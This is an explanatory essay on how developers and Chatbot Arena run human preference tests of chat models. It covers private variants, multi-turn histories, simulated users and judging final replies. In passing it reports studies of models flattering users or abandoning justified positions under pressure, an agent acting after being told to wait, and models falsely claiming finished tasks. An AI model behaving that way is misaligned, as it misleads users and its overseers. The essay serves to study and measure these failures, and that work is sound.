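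It still makes sense to choose the version with the highest win rate, since the versions usually differ in quality and that one is the most likely to be the best. But publishing the win rate that got it chosen is a mistake. A developer can avoid this by keeping a second set of prompts, running only the chosen version on it, and publishing that result. The second set stays useful only as long as its results don't influence further choices, so the developer has to keep paying for new prompts.

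### What outsiders cannot check

If the prompts are secret, nobody outside the company can repeat the test or look for mistakes in it. In a footnote about its internal safety benchmarks, Meta says it chose not to name the competitors it tested because outsiders can't reproduce the numbers. It did name competitors in its human preference tests, although those prompts were also private.

Win rates can also depend on what counts as a win. For Llama 3, Meta counted a win only when a rater called a reply "better" or "much better", not when the preference was slight. That rule is reasonable, but readers who want to include slight preferences can't recalculate the win rates without the individual verdicts.

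The developer also chooses the prompts, the rival models and which results to publish. To its credit, Meta reported some unflattering results, including that its largest Llama 3 model trailed Claude 3.5 Sonnet in coding and reasoning. But readers usually can't tell whether a company has published all its comparisons or only the favorable ones.

Testing also tends to make the test set less secret. Meta compared Llama 3 with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet through their APIs, the services that let outside software send messages to a company's models. To get a rival's reply, a developer must send the prompt to the rival's computers. The rival's terms may rule out training on the prompt, but the developer can't verify whether the rival complies.

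A company can keep and study the conversations that outsiders send to its models. Singh and colleagues, many of whom worked at the model developer Cohere, analyzed 197,217 conversations that Chatbot Arena had sent to Cohere's models. That doesn't show that any company has trained on a competitor's private test, and test prompts may be hard to pick out from millions of ordinary messages. If a rival's model is available to download, a developer can avoid the risk by running it on its own machines. The developer has to accept the risk with the most capable closed models or leave them out of the test.

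### Chatbot Arena's public alternative

Chatbot Arena replaces the secret test set with a constant supply of new prompts. Visitors can type whatever they like and keep chatting with two anonymous models until they are ready to vote (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The website reveals the models' names only after the vote. The person judging the replies is also the person who wanted the answer, which is rarely true of paid raters. By January 2024, the site had collected around 240,000 votes from 90,000 people.

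Most pairs of models meet rarely or never, so the site can't rank them by simple win rates. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every chat model a strength and assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where a and b are the strengths of A and B. The site then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. It publishes them on a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64 percent of the time.

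Using new questions from visitors only partly prevents memorization, because visitors repeat themselves. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 percent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Visitors' interests are also uneven. One released sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

Big developers see far more of these prompts than small ones, because every vote on a company's model starts with a prompt sent to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the site's data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 percent. Arena replies that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest companies often have several of the best models.

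### The dispute over private variants

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Chatbot Arena, which confused users who thought it was worse than models ranked below it. The likely reason, according to a press report from that month, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one users could get. The ranking may have been accurate for the version that visitors voted on, but users could learn little from it about the version available to them.

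Singh and colleagues then reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, or 43 including those on the site's separate image leaderboard. Google had tested 10. The developers could see how each variant did, release only the one they liked best, and keep the other scores hidden. The researchers found no academic laboratory that had tested variants privately during the three months they monitored.

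It is less clear how much this helps. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two incompatible figures from its simulation, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants and about 50 from testing twenty. Arena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive.

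Arena's figure is plausible if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes for each of 50 equal variants and no ties, the calculation used above for 500 prompts gives about 14 points. An 11-point advantage means winning 51.6 percent of the time, which matters only when models are close together on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues entered the same small model twice under different names, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena answers that these scores are within each other's margins of error. That is correct, but a developer that can publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise.

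New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from finding the variant Arena's visitors like best. Arena approves of this because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. That works if visitors' votes reflect what other users want. Maverick ranked high but disappointed its users, which is a reason to doubt that the votes always do.

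The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Arena says that it published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for. It also promised to state explicitly in a future version that all developers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy was unclear. Singh and colleagues had a stake in the dispute because, as they acknowledge, Cohere competes on the leaderboard.

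They mainly proposed that Arena set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time, and permanently publish every score. TechCrunch reported that Arena rejected both ideas. Arena said it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, which prevents a company from advertising the score of a model nobody can use. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by this answer because a company could still test dozens of models and release the one that scored highest.

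Arena did agree to label some scores "provisional" until the released model has collected 2,000 new votes. This is sensible, since votes cast after the developer chose which model to release can't have influenced that choice. But the label applies only when a developer has tested more than ten models in parallel. By the same arithmetic, the best of ten equally good variants still looks about 1.5 standard errors better than it is, compared with 2.2 for the best of 50, so most of the exaggeration can occur without triggering the label.

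### Arena as a business

Arena began as a university research project and is now a large company. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to its law firm (Cooley, *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A*, 2026). Its income comes from AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025 that sells model developers and other businesses detailed performance analysis based on Arena visitors' feedback. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that annualized revenue had reached $100 million. Arena's chief executive acknowledged that this income depends on how much customers use the service and isn't recurring.

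Arena raised another $200 million in October, at a valuation of $3.1 billion. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), quotes its announcement of the deal. Arena argued that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects that it is being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use. It has also added an alignment leaderboard, which covers whether models take actions nobody asked for, misattribute statements or facts, or falsely claim to have finished a task.

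Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks, so its claim to neutrality is open to question. This doesn't show that Arena favors them, but it gives Arena a reason to keep them happy, especially if they can easily spend less. A developer that wants an outside party to hold its test set will face a milder version of the same problem, because the developer will usually be paying that party.

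## Who writes the earlier replies in a multi-turn prompt

The replies in a logged conversation usually come from a different model than the one the developer wants to test, and the user's later messages respond to those replies. To test a new model on the user's fourth message, the developer has to decide what to use as the first three replies.

Suppose a user asks for a five-day plan for Rome. The model puts all the big museums on day three, and the user writes, "make the museum day cheaper". The developer can turn this logged conversation into a test in three ways.

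With a fixed history, both tested models receive the logged plan followed by the request. Both have to cut the cost of the same day, so a rater can compare their replies directly. But a model that would have spread the museums over several mornings has to continue a different plan, and the test doesn't show whether its own plan would have been cheaper from the start.

With a regenerated history, each model writes its own five-day plan and then receives the same second message. If one of the plans has no museum day, the request makes no sense. Even if both have one, it may be expensive in one plan and nearly free in the other, so the models get different tasks. The rater also has to read two plans instead of one.

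With a live user, a person reads each plan and responds to it. She might ask one model for cheaper museums and tell the other that day two involves too much walking. Every message fits the reply before it, and each model has to continue a conversation that contains its own earlier mistakes. But the two conversations soon cover different things, another person would have written different messages, and the developer has to pay for new conversations whenever the model changes. A simulated user, which is a language model instructed to play the user, costs much less.

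The choice predates ChatGPT. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes two main ways crowdworkers evaluated these systems. They either talked to a system and rated the conversation, or rated the system's reply to a context from a test set.

### What developers have done

Touvron and colleagues at Meta used fixed histories for Llama 2-Chat, which they had annotators produce in four ways. Annotators chatted with ChatGPT, chatted with Llama 2-Chat, saw replies from both and kept the better one at every turn, or alternated between the two models. The researchers wrote that they mixed these methods to "help ensure fairness".

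That precaution makes sense for comparing Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT, but it works less well for Meta's other comparisons, which used the same prompts. Llama 2-Chat had written some of the earlier replies, while Google's PaLM and open models such as Falcon and Vicuna had written none. Meta also didn't publish separate win rates for the four methods, which would have shown whether it mattered who wrote the history.

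For Llama 3, Meta's multi-turn prompts had between 2 and 11 turns.

NVIDIA built a public collection of over 40,000 human comparisons for training reward models, using user messages from public logs of ChatGPT conversations but replacing the logged replies. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company wanted no ChatGPT text in its data, even as context. NVIDIA had other models write new intermediate replies, showed raters only the new ones, and asked them to judge the last reply.

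The two competing models answered the same rewritten conversation, whereas in a regenerated history, as the term is used here, each model writes its own earlier replies. This approach has a drawback of each method, because the models continue replies that they mostly didn't write, and the user's messages respond to text that is no longer there. NVIDIA dropped every comparison in which a rater marked both responses as invalid, which may have removed some of the worst mismatches. The remaining mismatches probably do little harm in training data, but they would add noise to a test.

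Live tests also differ in who writes the earlier replies. Visitors to Chatbot Arena send each message to two models, and each model continues from its own replies, so a follow-up that suits one model's plan for Rome may not suit the other's. FFAEval, an evaluation method from 2023, avoids this by having one person talk to several models that share a single history. The person picks the best reply at each turn. Each follow-up then fits the conversation every model has received, but a model may again be continuing from replies that another model wrote.

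### Which model a fixed history favors

A common concern is that a fixed conversation history favors the model whose style it matches. This is a serious concern when a developer tests a new model on logs from its current product, because the current model wrote every earlier reply. If that model answers in long bulleted lists, the new model has to either imitate them or change style partway through the conversation.

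The bias can also run the other way. People often write a second message because the first reply let them down, so a log contains many of the old model's failures and none of the new model's. In a conversation from a public log, a user asked for citations and later complained, "The second one is not working." If a developer uses this conversation as a prompt, the old model has to fix its own mistake, while the new model gets a first attempt.

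That conversation comes from Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, who studied 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges each. They had each model reply once with the full history and once with a placeholder instead of every earlier reply, and GPT-5 judged which reply was better. Two fairly small models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-20B, did better with the full history when it contained the logged replies. When it contained their own replies, they did better with the placeholders. (Another passage in the paper describes some of the results for these two models as roughly tied, so the reversal may be small.)

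The logged replies came from GPT-4 and other commercial models. A likely explanation is that the small models benefited from a stronger model's replies and were hurt by their own. The evidence is indirect because the experiment compared each model with itself rather than with a rival. If this explanation is right, a developer that tests a small model on a large model's logs will overestimate how well the small model handles a long conversation.

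Models also copy mistakes from earlier replies. Huang and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for errors and unwanted habits that GPT-5.2 had carried over from earlier replies, and it flagged 104 of 729 responses, or 14.3 percent. In one example of the problem, a user asked to replace one data-analysis method with another, and the new code kept a setting that belonged to the old method. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 cases in the three most common categories disappeared, as expected, because there was nothing left to copy. GPT-5.2, which had no way of knowing that it hadn't written the unrelated text, once apologized for it, writing that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

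When another model wrote the earlier replies, any mistake in them is the same for both models in a pairwise comparison, so the comparison is fair in that respect. However, it tests which model recovers better from another model's errors, while users of the new model will mostly need it to recover from its own.

A shared conversation history may also make two models' replies more alike. When Meta removed ChatGPT's system prompt, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose mostly on single-message prompts. Assuming every prompt counted equally, its win rate on multi-turn prompts would have risen only from about 36 to 40 percent. ChatGPT may have followed the pattern of the earlier replies, so that losing its system prompt mattered less. The multi-turn prompts may also have differed from the single messages in other ways.

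A developer can measure the bias by using histories from both models and separating the results by which model wrote the history. If model A wins 56 percent of comparisons on histories it wrote and 48 percent on histories model B wrote, with no ties, then it wins 52 percent on a set with equal numbers of each, but would lose a test that used only B's histories.

### What a fixed history hides

Fixed histories also hide a model's own early mistakes, and balancing who writes the earlier replies doesn't fix this. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much those mistakes can matter. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, covering six tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems, and split each one into pieces.

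In one of the problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages supply the numbers, each revealing at most one piece of information. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and decides which piece to reveal next. The tested model replies to every message with its own earlier replies in the prompt, and the conversation ends when it gives a correct answer or the user has nothing left to reveal.

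The researchers tested 15 models and ran every conversation ten times. On average, models scored 39 percent lower than when they received the whole instruction at once. (One figure gives 35 percent, but the full results support 39.) The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a complete solution too early, and stick with it as new information arrived.

An extra experiment on four of the tasks helps to separate the effect of the earlier replies from the effect of the missing information. The numbers are average scores out of 100:

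| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces, in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece at a time | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece at a time, then all the pieces again | 76.6 | 66.5 |

In the second and fourth rows, the last message contains everything the model needs. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower in the fourth row, where that message followed a conversation containing its own premature answers. Much of that loss might not have appeared if a developer had replaced those answers with another model's careful replies.

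This casts doubt on the finding by Touvron and colleagues at Meta that Llama 2-Chat's win rate showed no trend as conversations got longer. If annotators have already settled the second reply, the test can't detect a model that would have gone wrong there and never recovered.

The split conversations are artificial, as Laban and Hayashi acknowledge. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which uses a very similar set-up, prints the instructions to the simulated user. They describe the user as "inherently lazy" and forbid it from revealing more than one piece per message. Few people talk like that. Laban and Hayashi nevertheless think they underestimated the problem, because their simulated user always supplies everything in the end and never goes off track. They may be right, but a real user can also spot a wrong assumption and correct it, which is hard for a simulated user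 that may only reveal the next piece. The result doesn't depend on splitting instructions finely. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even when the researchers split an instruction in two.

Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five models. On a scale of 0 to 100, scores fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for the small model Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest when it received whole instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost fewer points, so a ranking on single messages doesn't reliably show which model handles a conversation best. The test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may lose less.

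Li and colleagues also replayed the conversations with the same user messages but replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". Final scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, but they rose by 22.3 points on tasks that involved calling software functions and fell by 13.3 points on code, perhaps because an early draft of a program is useful to build on. A developer can't assume that replacing a model's own replies always raises its score. The replay also has the same weakness as a regenerated history, because a real user might have answered different replies differently, as the researchers point out.

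Developers can train models to do better in such conversations. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training raised a small Llama model's score on split instructions from 44.7 to 71.7 percent. Part of the training taught the model to hold back its answer while information was missing. A fixed-history test would not measure this skill, because the model would use it in the earlier replies, which the test takes from another source.

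Regenerated histories are still not an easy substitute, because repeated runs of the same split conversation gave very different results. For a given instruction, the gap between a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) and its bad ones (the 10th) averaged about 50 points. A developer who regenerates each history only once may be comparing one model's lucky conversation with another's unlucky one. Several runs per prompt would reduce the noise, but raters would have to read all of them.

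### Simulated users

A simulated user can respond to what the tested model actually wrote, which avoids the problem of the missing museum day. In the simplest version, the same model plays both sides. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) had raters compare whole conversations, some between a crowdworker and a model and others between two copies of the same model. But a simulated user that is a copy of the tested model is unlikely to misunderstand its replies in the ways a stranger would.

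Recent simulations give the user a character. For *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared 806 tasks in six areas, including health, coding, customer service and travel, and tested 20 models. Each simulated user had a card describing its knowledge, preferences and manner, which the tested model never saw. In five of the six areas, the researchers saved the tested model's first reply to the opening question, and every simulated user continued from that reply. This gave all of a model's conversations the same starting point without inserting another model's text.

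Averaged over all the models, task scores differed between the easiest and hardest types of user by 9.0 points in customer service and 8.1 in coding, but only 1.6 in mathematics. Individual models varied more. GPT-6 Astra, for example, completed 94.7 percent of customer-service tasks with self-doubting customers but 72.0 percent with customers who asked for reasons. The three best models had overall averages within 3 points of each other, so a different mix of users could plausibly change their order.

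When a simulated user stops talking also affects the score. In the finance tasks, users without a character card left after the first reply in 60 percent of conversations, compared with 7 percent for users with a card. The longer conversations scored 1.9 points higher on average, mainly because the grading gave credit for material covered in any of the model's replies. More questions therefore gave the model more chances to earn credit, whether or not its final advice improved.

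Deng and colleagues also had a model check whether the simulated users kept to their cards and to the facts of the task. In the five areas with a pass-or-fail check, 95.7 percent of conversations passed on average. The checker was mainly GPT-6 Luna, one of the 20 models being tested. More importantly, a simulated patient can follow its card perfectly and still not behave like a patient. The researchers say that the checks don't establish that the simulation matches human behavior, and that their characters don't represent real users in the right proportions.

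Simulated users are therefore best for finding failures that would not appear with a fixed history, such as a travel assistant that books a car after the user asked it to wait. They are less reliable for predicting which model people will prefer. A developer with a log of real conversations can at least check simulated users against it by comparing message length, how often users change the subject, and when they give up.

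### Where to cut the conversation

A developer that uses logged conversations also has to choose which user message comes last in the prompt. The last message in the log is often a poor choice, because many conversations end with something like "thanks, that's perfect". Two competent models will both say that the user is welcome, and the rater will call a tie. If a fifth of the prompts ended this way, a model that won 60 percent on the others, with ties counted as half, would score 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58 percent overall. Dropping these ties would restore the 60 percent, but the developer would still have paid raters for comparisons that don't help distinguish the models.

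Cutting each conversation at the last real request solves that problem but introduces a bias. The user stopped asking after that request because they were satisfied, gave up or ran out of time. No prompt would end with a request from the middle of a conversation, when the user is still correcting and refining.

When a developer cuts conversations at random points to make prompts, the sampling method affects how likely each message is to be chosen. If the developer picks a conversation at random and then picks one of its messages, each message has a 1 in 2 chance once a two-message conversation is chosen, but only a 1 in 10 chance once a ten-message conversation is chosen. If the test should reflect the average message, the developer can make a conversation's chance of selection proportional to its number of messages. It is also better to take only one cut from each conversation, because two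 prompts that share most of their text tend to produce similar verdicts and so provide less information than prompts from two separate conversations.

How much the earlier conversation matters depends on the kind of user message that ends the prompt. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the user messages after the first in each conversation. It classified 36.4 percent as standalone, such as a request to describe a film that Christopher Nolan never made. Another 30.5 percent gave concrete feedback on an earlier reply, such as asking for a more inviting opening, and 33.1 percent referred back without concrete feedback. The sample came from public logs and contained mostly English conversations of medium length, so the proportions could differ a lot for another product.

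When the last message can be answered without the earlier ones, the prompt is close to a single-message prompt with a long preamble, and it matters much less who wrote the earlier replies. A developer that wants to test conversation skills should count these prompts separately, because mixing them in makes differences in those skills harder to see.

The sorting also helps a developer choose the history. A developer can regenerate the history before a message like "Reflect on your response", which makes sense after almost any reply. The logged reply has to stay when the user wrote "The second one is not working", because that message makes sense only after the reply that prompted it. Discarding such messages would make regeneration easier but also remove many of the complaints and corrections that make a conversation different from a series of separate questions.

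## Judging only the final response

The developer still has to tell raters what to judge and has four main options. Raters can compare the final responses to one prompt, as Meta's raters did for Llama 2-Chat. They can compare the models' replies at every turn while a conversation continues. They can read two whole conversations, one with each model, and choose the model that did better. Or the developer can check only whether the user ended up with what they wanted, such as a program that runs.

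### Why developers judge one reply

With a fixed history, both models answer the same message after the same conversation, whereas separate conversations soon diverge. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) had people chat with two models for at least three turns and sent every message to both, so that different follow-up questions wouldn't influence the verdict.

Judging a single reply also lets the developer trace the user's verdict to that reply. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rating of a whole conversation can't identify which reply disappointed the user. Such a rating also gives too little weight to the few turns that mattered most.

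Final-response tests are cheap because the developer can reuse logged conversations instead of paying people to hold new ones with each model. They also match the format of common training data. *AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) tested model judges on public preference data from three sources, in which every item was a conversation with two candidate last replies. A developer that already collects such data can use the same raters and software for a test.

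The match with training data has a drawback, though. If raters who see one reply at a time tend to reward a bad habit, the model will learn that habit in training, and raters will reward it again in the test.

### The clarifying question

Guessing what the user meant may be one such habit. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated user who asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Without asking any questions, Model A writes a program that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words such as "the". The user objects and the model revises its program, but the final version is still wrong. Model B first asks how the user wants the text split and how to handle errors, and its program passes every test.

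The winner depends on what the rater judges:

| What the rater judges | Likely winner |
|---|---|
| The first reply | A, which wrote a program while B only asked questions |
| Every reply | Neither, since A wins the first turn and B the last |
| The whole conversation | B, unless the rater dislikes answering questions |
| Whether the user got a working program | B |

Wu and colleagues scored the two first replies automatically and got a similar split. A model judge rated A's reply more helpful. Both replies scored zero for task success, since A's program was wrong and B hadn't written one yet. B scored much higher when the score was based on a simulation of the next few turns.

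In a final-response test, the result also depends on where the developer cuts the conversation. If the prompt ends with the original request, A probably wins. If it ends after the user has explained what they want, both models get the explanation without having to ask, so raters can't tell which model would have asked.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that chat models rarely ask for clarification because the people who rate training data see only one reply. They propose judging the exchange after the user has answered the question and the model has replied again. They also consider several users, because people can mean different things by the same words. Suppose three people ask who won the football championship, and two mean soccer while one means American football. Assuming soccer satisfies two of them,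 while asking which sport they mean can satisfy all three. But a rater who means soccer and sees only the first reply from each model will probably prefer the correct answer to the question.

Three small models scored 4 to 5 percent higher on F1, a measure of accuracy, when trained on preferences of this kind than when trained on the usual kind. Because the users were simulated, the experiment is stronger evidence for the remedy than for the suspicion about human raters.

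Real people seem willing to answer clarifying questions. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) gave each of 100 ambiguous questions to three annotators and asked whether they would rather answer a clarifying question first or get answers to every possible meaning at once. The majority preferred the clarifying question in 59 percent of cases and the full list in 33 percent. The test didn't compare a clarifying question with a confident guess.

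However, developers shouldn't simply tell raters to reward questions. In one test, Wu and colleagues' model asked for clarification on 52.8 percent of ambiguous questions and about 28 percent of clear ones, compared with 15.4 percent and about 4 percent for GPT-4o. A good question also doesn't help if the model then gives a bad answer, which *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies as the main remaining weakness. To test for this, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user, supplying the missing information if the model had asked about the right ambiguity and replying "irrelevant" otherwise.

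### Faults that build up over a conversation

Touvron and colleagues listed this problem among the limitations of their Llama 2 tests: "We only evaluate the final generation of a multi-turn conversation." They suggested asking models to complete a task and having people rate the overall experience.

Final-response tests catch some failures that involve earlier turns. Early versions of Llama 2-Chat tended to stop following an instruction, such as to answer briefly, after a few turns. A rater who has read the conversation can see that the last reply doesn't follow the instruction. *TurnWise* (2026) measures a related effect by comparing a model's reply at the end of a conversation with the same model's reply to an equivalent single message. A win rate below 50 percent means the model did worse in the conversation.

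Ding and Tan (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Interaction*, argue that overall preference scores hide how well models clarify and revise their answers. In their example, a beginner whose program plays no sound says they don't understand the first explanation. One model then repeats the general principle, while the other gives step-by-step instructions. But a rater who compared only those second replies would easily see the difference, so the example actually supports including multi-turn prompts.

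Contradiction and repetition are harder to catch. If another model wrote the history, the tested model has no earlier statements of its own to contradict. A model that ends every reply with the same offer of help may seem polite to someone who reads only one reply. Repetition was one reason Li and colleagues developed ACUTE-EVAL, in which raters compare whole conversations.

Wu and colleagues had 201 people each write a document with one of three assistants: a small Llama model, the same model with instructions to ask questions, and a version trained to collaborate. Participants rated the conversation every three turns. One user of the plain model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". The plain model's ratings fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while the other two assistants' ratings rose.

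The study also measured how long people took, which raters can't judge from one reply. Compared with the plain model, people finished 10.4 percent faster with the trained model and took about 6 percent longer with the model that had only been told to ask questions. One user complained that the model told to ask questions kept asking the same things, though each question might have looked sensible to a rater who saw it alone.

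Slow drift toward the user's opinion is another fault that raters can miss. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) based its main results on the last reply of each conversation, but also recorded the model's position at every turn. In 44 percent of conversations with a simulated user who held a definite view, the model started with a different position and ended with the user's. This drift was more common under direct questioning (51.0 percent) than in debates (36.3 percent). Yet models sided with the user more often overall in debates, because they conceded from the first turn. Raters who saw only the last reply couldn't tell a model that gave in immediately from one that gave in under pressure.

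*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in 390 conversations designed to provoke flattery or unjustified agreement. In each, a simulated user sent five messages, adapting them to the model's replies, and a model judge scored the whole conversation. The failure rate ranged from 26.2 percent for Grok 4.6 to 64.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The most common failure was abandoning a justified position without new evidence, which a rater can recognize only by knowing the model's earlier position.

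Of the failures the judge cited, 94 percent came after the first reply. With five replies per conversation, 80 percent would come after the first even if every reply were equally risky, so risk grows less over a conversation than the 94 percent figure suggests. The failure rates are also high by design, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the tested models, had failed. *SPINE* (2026) applies pressure for up to 25 turns, but Pulipaka and colleagues object that its conversations resemble cross-examination.

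### Experiments that compared the methods

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* compared five ways of judging, using chatbots that are long out of date. Crowdworkers chatted with the models for six turns while playing an assigned character.

Two of the methods used one model at a time, and the worker either judged each reply during the conversation or rated the model out of five at the end. In a third method, the worker saw two models' replies at every turn and chose one, and the conversation continued from that reply. In the last two, workers compared a pair of finished conversations and chose the better speaker. The models had held these conversations with people in one method and with copies of themselves in the other.

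The researchers compared BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, with three alternatives. One was the same model without a minimum reply length, so its replies were shorter. Another had only 90 million parameters. The third was the same size as BlenderBot but had no special training on dialogue. The table gives BlenderBot's win rate in percent, averaged over three questions about which model workers preferred, which seemed more human and which was more interesting:

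| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against the model without dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, every turn | 79 | 53 | 90 |
| Two models, whole conversations with people | 80 | 59 | 61 |
| Two models, whole conversations with themselves | 79 | 56 | 64 |
| One model, every turn | 56 | 55 | 62 |
| One model, mark at the end | 61 | 63 | 71 |

The researchers expected BlenderBot to be the better model in each pair, so they treated a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method. Comparing replies at every turn worked best against the model without dialogue training. They suggest that a nonsensical reply is obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation but less so to someone reading it later. Ratings given at the end of a conversation worked best against the smaller model, where the differences were subtle. The researchers say that comparing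 whole conversations helped detect the difference in reply length, but on average this method did barely better than comparing replies at every turn.

The 90 percent figure is high partly because of how it was calculated. The researchers ignored the first turn and counted each conversation as a win for the model that won most of the other five. On the preference question, BlenderBot won 82 percent of those turns but 93 percent of the conversations. If the turns were independent, a model that won 82 percent of them would win a majority of five about 96 percent of the time. Still, 82 percent is well above the 70 percent that BlenderBot won when workers compared whole conversations with people.

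The whole-conversation comparisons used ACUTE-EVAL. Two conversations often differ in topic and in the person the model is talking to, so one comparison is weak evidence about the models. Li and colleagues recommend showing each pair of conversations only once and using as many different pairs as possible. When they compared a model with itself, the results were close to 50–50, as they should be.

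A developer can't easily choose a method from these results, because it doesn't know in advance how two models differ. *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup* (Liu, Lange and colleagues, 2023) raised this objection and compared several ways of judging every turn, without assuming which model was better. Workers held 1,037 usable conversations with four models based on GPT-2. Some had to choose the best reply at each turn, while others could select every reply they found appropriate, or none.

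Judging one model at a time was the least sensitive approach. For comparisons of two models, Liu and colleagues planned on 196 turns if workers had to choose one reply and 667 if they could select both or neither. Forcing a choice probably saves fewer turns than it appears to. The standard formula gives about 196 turns for detecting a 60–40 split, a 20-point gap between the models, but about 780 for a 55–45 split. Forcing a choice can also exaggerate the difference between two models whose replies are equally good or equally bad.

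Liu and colleagues treated each turn as a separate sample, though they acknowledged that the quality of a conversation depends on more than the quality of each turn.

### Whether whole conversations are worth the cost

More recent results suggest that one reply can be a poor guide to the rest of a conversation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) had participants choose between a human's reply and a model's at 23 turns of a dialogue. The model's reply got less than half the votes at 20 of them, but its share ranged from 5 percent at turn 12 to 68 percent at turn 19. A test using only turn 19 would have wrongly favored the model. Judging replies at different points in many conversations solves this problem, but raters still don't see how each model's own replies fit together.

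Conversation length can also change the ranking. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models produced medical conversations of four lengths, and the same models judged them. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked first in two-turn conversations and eighth in eight-turn ones. The judges favored their own conversations, but this bias didn't consistently grow or shrink with length, so it probably doesn't explain Qwen's drop in rank. Laban and Hayashi likewise found that tests made up of self-contained turns overestimate how well models handle conversations.

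Judging only the final response saves less than half the reading needed to compare whole conversations, though reading time is the usual reason given for it. Suppose a conversation has n turns and all replies are about the same length. A rater who compares final responses reads n − 1 earlier replies and two new ones, or n + 1 in total, while a rater who compares two whole conversations reads 2n. For a ten-turn conversation, the totals are 11 and 20. Comparing two replies at every turn of a shared conversation also means reading 2n replies, but it produces n verdicts instead of one. Those verdicts are likely to be related, so they give less information than n verdicts from separate conversations.

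Reading time made little difference in the BlenderBot experiment. On average, workers took about 67 seconds to compare two whole conversations and 89 seconds to make a comparison at one turn, when they also had to write messages. But those conversations were short small talk, and current models write much longer replies.

Producing the conversations probably costs more. Wu and colleagues paid $10 for each one, which took 28.4 minutes on average. Liu and colleagues paid only $0.60 to $1, but for casual chat rather than work on a document.

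A rating of a whole conversation also mixes many causes. A low mark may reflect one wrong answer, an irritating tone or too many questions. The rating may also depend too much on how the conversation ended. In the BlenderBot experiment, workers' verdicts on later replies were more closely related to their final marks than their verdicts on earlier replies were, which suggests they remembered the later replies better.

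Researchers can separate some of these causes by asking for more than one judgment. *InterMT* (2025) contains human judgments of individual turns and whole conversations on nine dimensions. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) collected 40 labels for each of 400 conversations, but needed 18 rating tasks.

Model judges could make detailed ratings cheaper, but they are poor at predicting what a particular user thinks of a reply. Wang and colleagues tested them on 6,474 replies that the original users had rated. Scores from general-purpose judges correlated at most 0.21 with the users' own, and a judge given each user's past ratings reached only 0.36.

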